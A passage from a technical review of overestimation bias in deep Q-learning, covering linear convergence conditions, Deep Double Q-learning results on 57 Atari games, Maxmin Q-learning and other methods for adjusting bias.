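Guaranteeing that learning converges might avoid these outcomes. *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation* (Lim and Lee, 2025) gives a new condition under which linear Q-learning converges to a single solution, as long as a fixed policy collects the data. Roughly, each weight's tendency to correct its own error must be stronger than the combined influence of all the other weights. Tables of Q-values satisfy the condition if the data covers every state and action. Other linear functions can satisfy it with a strong enough penalty on large weights, although the penalty also changes the solution.

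Under this condition, the guarantee covers only whether the weights stop changing. Lim and Lee found an example that meets the condition, but its single solution still gives a sub-optimal policy.

The guarantee also weakens when the agent collects its own data with an ε-greedy policy, because the data changes abruptly whenever the greedy action changes. In one example, the problem has either no solution or several, depending on ε, even though the condition holds. In another, raising ε creates a solution with an optimal policy, but Q-learning can't converge to that solution. More exploration therefore does not reliably lead to a better final policy.

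*Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (2026) adds an example in which the linear function can represent the optimal values exactly, yet the equation that Q-learning is meant to solve has two solutions under the greedy policy. Like the runs by Gopalan and Thoppe, it shows that Q-learning can still fail when the function can represent the optimal values, because the function also has to behave well for all the policies the agent passes through while learning.

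### From linear examples to Asterix

DQN's network has well over a million weights, while Gopalan and Thoppe's function has two weights for four action values. The difference matters because many of the bad resting points arise when the approximator has to share weights between states that have little in common. Fu and colleagues concluded from small test problems that this kind of error is not a major difficulty for powerful networks, which can fit their targets closely. Schaul and colleagues doubt for a similar reason that policy oscillation explains churn. If a lack of capacity caused churn, larger networks should have less of it, but in their experiments wider and deeper networks had more.

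A large network must still extrapolate to states and actions that its data rarely covers, so capacity doesn't entirely remove the problem. The failure that Young and Sutton describe depends on such extrapolation, because the agent estimates the value of the path it isn't taking from what it learned on the path it is taking. The tandem experiments showed that deep networks on Atari make serious errors of this kind when the agent can't test its estimates by acting on them. An online DQN agent can test its estimates, but doing so didn't help in the two-path example.

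A more basic difference is that the convergence theorem needs step sizes to shrink towards zero, while DQN keeps its step size constant. Around 9% of an Atari agent's greedy actions change at every update, so the agent never settles as a linear one can. The theory may still describe where the average update pushes the network, but noise could move the network out of a weak trap or into a different one.

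The theory has some points in its favour as an explanation of the Asterix collapse. Under the theory, an agent can start with a good policy and lose it through further training, as happened in two of Gopalan and Thoppe's three runs. It is also possible for every run to fail in the same way, as all seven DQN runs did in the Averaged-DQN experiment.

But the theorem applies only if the weights stay bounded, and an agent's value estimates would level off if it settled at a resting point. In Asterix, DQN's estimates kept climbing while its score fell. Song and colleagues also saw DQN's gradients explode, which suggests that the weights were far from a resting point.

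The remedies that worked in Asterix are further evidence against this explanation. Double DQN has the same resting points as DQN, and so does Averaged-DQN, because all the networks in the average are the same once learning has settled. If a bad resting point had caused the collapse, both methods could have helped only by leading the agent to a better one in nearly every run. A simpler explanation is that they stopped the estimates from growing out of control. The success of softmax DQN doesn't help distinguish between these explanations, because its target differs from DQN's even when the two networks are identical, so it has different resting points.

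The linear results therefore describe another way an agent can end up with a lasting bad policy, and probably not the way DQN failed in Asterix. They fit the phrase "asymptotically sub-optimal" more literally than the Asterix collapse does, because they concern a policy that stays bad in the limit of training. On Atari, this failure would look like a mediocre score that stops improving while the value estimates stay steady, so researchers looking only for inflated values could easily miss it.

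## Deep Double Q-learning and whether less bias means better play

If overestimation still holds Double DQN back, an agent that overestimates less should score higher. Nagarajan and colleagues tested this on 57 Atari games with Deep Double Q-learning, which trains two value functions instead of Double DQN's one. In most games, overestimation decreased and scores rose. When the researchers lowered the estimates further, scores stopped improving, and in one version they fell sharply.

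### Two value functions that train each other

Double DQN's two networks share many of their errors, because its target network is a recent copy of its online network. The original Double Q-learning avoided this by learning two separate tables. An earlier version of the Deep Double Q-learning paper, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*, breaks that algorithm down into three features:

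- One set of estimates chooses the next action and a different set values it.
- Both sets learn, and each supplies values for the other's targets.
- Each transition trains only one of the two sets.

Double DQN has only the separation of choice and valuation. Deep Double Q-learning also trains two functions, with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and gives each its own target network. The target for the first function is

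$$r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta_1^-);\ \theta_2^-\big),$$

and the target for the second swaps the two sets of weights. If the first function overvalues an action and therefore chooses it, the excess enters the target only if the second function overvalues the same action.

Both networks in this formula stay fixed between copies, so the targets are steadier than Double DQN's. To test how much this mattered, Nagarajan and colleagues also tried choosing the action with the online network. With shared hidden layers, the scores were mostly similar, though fixed targets did better in Phoenix and Double Dunk. Steadier targets are therefore unlikely to explain most of the method's advantage.

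Every eighth step, the algorithm draws a separate batch of 32 transitions for each function and updates both. The batches come from the same replay buffer. Each function uses a transition about four times on average before a newer one replaces it, so roughly 96% of transitions train both functions at some point.

The researchers compared three ways of building the two functions:

- **Two heads:** one network with two output layers, so the functions share every hidden layer. This is the standard version.
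- **Partly shared:** the functions share only some of the hidden layers.
- **Separate networks:** the functions share no weights.

The two-head version has a second output layer, which adds about 9,200 weights to Double DQN when there are 18 actions. That is less than 1% of the total, so the extra capacity can't explain a better score.

### Results on 57 games

Nagarajan and colleagues trained each agent for 200 million frames with sticky actions, all 18 joystick actions and five random seeds per game. They used the Adam optimiser with a squared-error loss, a stronger combination than the 2015 experiments used. They measured overestimation against the agent's own nearly greedy play.

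Double DQN overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where it never scored. The two-head version also generally overestimated, but by less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games. It played better than Double DQN in 47 games, judged by average score over all of training.

The researchers combined scores across games using the interquartile mean. They pooled the human-normalised scores of all 285 runs, dropped the top and bottom quarters, and averaged the rest. This stops a few games with enormous scores from dominating, as they do in an ordinary mean, and uses far more of the data than a median. The two-head version's interquartile mean was 31% higher than Double DQN's.

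The new method's lead is just as clear in the final scores, which average the last three tests of each run. Its two-head version scored higher in 48 games, lower in eight and the same in Montezuma's Revenge. In the 2015 comparison from standard starts, Double DQN beat DQN in only 30 games and lost in 18, and those scores came from the best policy of each run. The new result is therefore better evidence of an improvement that lasts until the end of training.

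Some of the improvement may come from fewer failed runs. In Pong, where these agents usually score close to a perfect 21, Double DQN averaged 10.8 and the two-head version 19.8. Four good runs and one complete failure would produce an average like Double DQN's.

Scores improved in 47 games but overestimation fell in only 42, so at least five games, and possibly as many as 15, had better scores without a reduction in the final bias. Even where both improved, better play may have caused part of the reduction.

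### Lowering the estimates further

The three architectures are roughly a dose-response test, since the functions become more independent as they share fewer layers. If overestimation were the main limit on the agent's performance, scores should keep rising until the bias reaches zero.

| Version | Estimates compared with returns | Interquartile mean, compared with Double DQN | Games with a higher final score than Double DQN |
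|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | usually too high | +31% | 48 |
| Partly shared | lower, often below the returns | +32% | 44 |
| Separate networks | lowest, often below the returns | +23% | 35 |

The partly shared version reduced the estimates much further than the two-head version did, but the overall score hardly changed. The version with separate networks lowered the estimates again and lost some of the gain in score, but it still beat Double DQN overall. Underestimating in many games therefore hurt performance less than whatever limited Double DQN.

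Individual games responded very differently:

| Game | Double DQN | Two heads | Partly shared | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 13,372 | 22,896 | 26,852 | 27,554 |
| Demon Attack | 9,060 | 10,496 | 91,867 | 99,211 |
| Seaquest | 6,415 | 19,617 | 30,658 | 9,693 |
| Phoenix | 6,246 | 14,372 | 5,121 | 5,085 |
| Venture | 629 | 1,160 | 6 | 0 |
| H.E.R.O. | 27,156 | 18,282 | 13,710 | 13,596 |

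Asterix, the game with the best evidence that overestimation does harm, improved at every step, as expected. H.E.R.O. got worse at every step. Seaquest improved and then fell back, which resembles what happened when Song and colleagues lowered its estimates with a softmax target. An average over 57 games doesn't show these opposite trends.

Nagarajan and colleagues also gave each function its own replay buffer, half the usual size, and sent each new transition to one of the two at random. They tried this on 11 games, including six that earlier researchers had used to study overestimation. With two heads, the bias fell close to zero and the scores were slightly worse. The estimates fell even further with separate networks, and performance dropped substantially.

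The two-head version gives the more informative result. Its average bias was close to zero, yet it played these games no better than the standard version, which overestimated more.

However, with separate buffers, each function trains on only half of the agent's experience and uses each transition about eight times instead of four, which makes overfitting more likely. Two heads can compensate because data from both buffers train the hidden layers they share. Separate networks share no layers, which may be why separate buffers hurt them so much more.

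Shared layers may be valuable even with a single buffer. Each update trains them on 64 transitions and two sets of targets, and Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that learning two related predictions at once produces better features. When the functions are separate, each network must learn separately to recognise a missile or a ladder. Some of the drop in performance in H.E.R.O. or Venture could come from this separation rather than from lower estimates.

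Making the two functions more independent can also make training fragile. The researchers normally started both functions from the same random weights. In three games, separate networks that started from different weights learned less well when the target networks were copied more often. Different starting weights should make the functions' errors less alike, which is the purpose of double estimation, but each function is then trained with estimates that are initially unrelated to its own.

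The dose-response test shows that a lower bias doesn't guarantee better play. It doesn't measure how much the bias itself harms play, because each step that reduced the overestimation also changed the features, the data or the stability of training.

### Fewer updates as an alternative explanation

Deep Double Q-learning updates its functions every eight steps, whereas Double DQN updates its network every four. The number of updates per step is called the replay ratio. Fewer updates might lower the bias on their own, because each update can spread an inflated estimate to earlier states. They might also improve play by reducing overfitting.

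Nagarajan and colleagues checked both possibilities:

| Test | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Double Q-learning with updates every four steps | 11 | still less overestimation than Double DQN, but lower scores than with updates every eight steps |
| Double DQN with updates every eight steps | 57, three runs each | about the same score as the usual Double DQN |

The extra updates did not bring the bias back to Double DQN's level, so the lower replay ratio can't be the only reason for the lower bias. Double DQN also didn't benefit from fewer updates, so the lower ratio alone doesn't explain the new method's better scores. The second test probably also controls for the age of the target networks. The researchers copied weights to these networks every 7,500 updates, which is every 30,000 steps for Double DQN but every 60,000 for the new method. If they kept that interval in the test, Double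 DQN with fewer updates had targets as old as the new method's and still didn't improve.

The two changes may still work best together. Training two functions on each other's estimates seems to need slow, steady updates, even though Double DQN can do without them. Since every update can change the agent's policy in many states, a lower replay ratio also gives the buffer more data from each policy. Doubling the updates preserved the agent's lower bias but reduced its advantage in play, which is further evidence that less bias doesn't always mean better play.

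Neither test addresses one remaining difference. In test games, Deep Double Q-learning takes the action with the highest average value across its two functions. Averaging cancels some of the random error in each function, which can by itself improve the choice of action, as it may have done in Averaged-DQN. It can also lower the measured bias, because an action is less likely to be chosen due to a chance overestimate. Testing each function alone would show how much of the improvement depends on averaging.

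### Two small problems with opposite answers

Reducing the bias might also remove optimism that helps the agent. Lan and colleagues constructed two nearly identical problems, and optimism helps in one and hurts in the other. In both, the agent starts in state A. Going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to state B, which has eight actions, each of which ends the episode with a reward of $\mu$ plus a random number between −1 and 1.

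The labels on their graphs give $\mu$ as +0.1 in one problem and −0.1 in the other, although the text says +1 and −1. Going left is the right choice only when $\mu$ is positive. In both problems, taking the maximum over B's eight actions, whose rewards are noisy, makes going left look better than it is.

| | Left is better ($\mu = +0.1$) | Right is better ($\mu = -0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | learns the optimal policy fastest | learns it, but more slowly |
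| Double Q-learning | settles on a worse policy | learns the optimal policy fastest |

A rough calculation shows why Q-learning can eventually learn the right policy in both problems. With a constant step size $\alpha$ and a fresh reward at every update, the standard deviation of each estimate is that of the reward times $\sqrt{\alpha/(2-\alpha)}$. For the step size of 0.01 that Lan and colleagues used, the standard deviation of each estimate is 0.041, and the highest of eight such estimates is on average about 0.06 too high. Q-learning's estimate for going left would then be 0.16 in the first problem and −0.04 in the second, both on the correct side of zero. The real errors were probably larger, because the agents reused rewards from a small replay buffer, but Q-learning still reached the right policy in both cases.

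Lan and colleagues attribute double Q-learning's failure in the first problem to underestimation. Once an agent estimates that going left is worth less than zero, it goes left only in the 5% of episodes where a random move takes it there, so it corrects the mistake slowly. It corrects an overestimate much faster. The same asymmetry applies to the eight actions in B. After an action yields a few unlucky rewards, the agent tries it less often, so its low estimate lasts longer than a high one would.

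The best argument that overestimation can help exploration depends on where the noise is. Lan and colleagues expect overestimation to be useful when the most unpredictable parts of a problem are also the most valuable, and wasteful when they are the least valuable. Atari games could contain both kinds of region, which could partly explain why lowering the estimates affects the games so differently.

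### Bias as an adjustable setting

Lan and colleagues concluded that the amount of bias should be adjustable. Their method, Maxmin Q-learning, trains $N$ value functions and uses the lowest of their estimates for each action:

$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\min_{i} Q^i(s',a').$$

With $N = 1$ this is Q-learning. Suppose the next state has $m$ equally good actions and the errors are independent and uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, as in Thrun and Schwartz's calculation. The average excess before discounting is then

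$$\varepsilon\,(1-2t), \qquad t = \prod_{k=1}^{m}\frac{k}{k+1/N}.$$

If the size of the errors stays the same as $N$ grows, this gives the following values, as multiples of $\varepsilon$:

| Value functions | 2 actions | 18 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 2 | −0.07 | 0.59 |
| 5 | −0.52 | −0.02 |
| 8 | −0.67 | −0.31 |

Five functions almost remove the bias in a state with 18 equally good actions, but they undervalue a state with two such actions by about half of $\varepsilon$, so no single setting is right for both. An agent tuned to have no bias on average could still undervalue some states and overvalue others, which could make it rank actions wrongly.

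Lan and colleagues tested Maxmin with neural networks on seven small games, including four from MinAtar, with 20 runs each. It did as well as the alternatives or better. In Pixelcopter and MinAtar's version of Asterix, using more value functions slowed early learning but led to better final scores. They suggest that Maxmin explored more at the start. This seems to conflict with their argument that underestimation discourages exploration, so the relationship between underestimation and exploration is probably more complicated than the small problems suggest.

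Waltz and Okhrin (2022), in *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing*, control the bias with a statistical test. Their method finds the action with the highest estimate, tests which of the others are significantly worse, and averages the highest estimate with those of the actions that are not. The significance level of the test controls the bias. At a level of 0.5 the result is the ordinary maximum, and lower levels bring more actions into the average, which lowers the estimate.

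They tried it on a similar two-state problem, where going left loses 0.1 on average and random moves alone send the agent left 5% of the time. After 500 episodes, averaged over 100,000 runs, Q-learning still went left almost 10% of the time and Double Q-learning about 6%. Levels of 0.1 or lower came close to 5%. But a level of 0.4 did worse than Q-learning. Its initial overestimation was smaller, but the agent needed more experience to correct it. The peak of an overestimation curve can therefore be misleading, because a modest bias that persists can do more harm than a large one that the agent quickly corrects.

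Waltz and Okhrin also report that some researchers would make the value estimates as accurate as possible and use a separate method for exploration, instead of relying on optimistic estimates. A separate method can target actions the agent has rarely tried, which the maximisation bias does not reliably do. The success of overestimation in a small problem therefore doesn't make it a good exploration strategy in general.

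### What removing double estimation costs

Hessel and colleagues removed Double DQN's target from Rainbow, an agent that already played well, and found little change in the median score and mixed effects in individual games. Other components mattered much more. The full agent beat the versions without prioritised replay or multi-step returns in 53 of 57 games.

Rainbow's upper limit of 10 on returns may have made Double DQN's target redundant, but it can also erase differences between actions. If two actions are really worth 12 and 14, the network can value neither above 10 and may value them equally. Rainbow still reached a median score of 223% from standard starts, compared with 117% for Double DQN. An agent can evidently play very well while undervaluing its returns, as long as it ranks its actions well enough.

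A later test outside Atari gave a similar result. The agent in *Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning* (2022), also based on *Rainbow*'s design, controls simulated bodies by dividing continuous movements into discrete choices. Removing double Q-learning made little difference to the final reward on most tasks, but on Humanoid, one of the most complex, double Q-learning and prioritised replay both improved learning.

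These ablations show that the benefit of correcting overestimation depends on the agent's other components, since multi-step returns and a limited range of values also keep estimates down. They don't show that overestimation is harmless in plain DQN.

### Correcting some actions more than others

Döring and colleagues built their method, ADDQ, around the fact that a bias changes the agent's choice only when it differs between actions. In their problem with a left and a right side, Q-learning can prefer the worse side because its rewards are noisier. Double Q-learning can make the opposite mistake by undervaluing the better side. In an extended version of the problem, both methods can fail with the same rewards.

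ADDQ trains two functions that each predict a whole distribution of returns, and it uses the spread of that distribution as a guide to where overestimation is likely. For each update, it mixes the Q-learning target with the Double Q-learning target:

| Variance of the action's predicted return, relative to the average for that state | Weight on Q-learning | Weight on Double Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
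| below 75% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 75% to 125% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| above 125% | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Döring and colleagues tested this on ten Atari games with ten seeds each, using two ways of representing the distributions. ADDQ scored higher overall than either method it combines and, unlike them, never failed completely in a game. This supports the idea that an agent benefits from correcting some estimates more than others. However, the Atari tests did not include a version that mixed the two targets in fixed proportions, so some of the benefit could come simply from using an intermediate amount of bias.

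Li and colleagues, in their 2026 study of problems with many actions, offer another way to choose an intermediate amount of bias. Their method takes the $K$ actions with the highest estimates under one function and uses the other function's highest estimate among them as the target. With $K = 1$ this is Double Q-learning, and with $K$ equal to the number of actions it is an ordinary maximum over the second function's estimates. Because $K$ is the same everywhere, the method can adjust the general level of the estimates but, unlike ADDQ, doesn't respond to how uncertain each action is.

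The best amount of correction also depends on the type of task. Döring and colleagues found that ADDQ did better on simulated robots than the two methods it combines, but far worse than a clipped estimator, which uses the lower of two estimates. They attribute this to more severe overestimation in those tasks. Lowering estimates strongly can therefore work best on simulated robots, but the separate networks of Deep Double Q-learning lowered them more than was useful in most Atari games.
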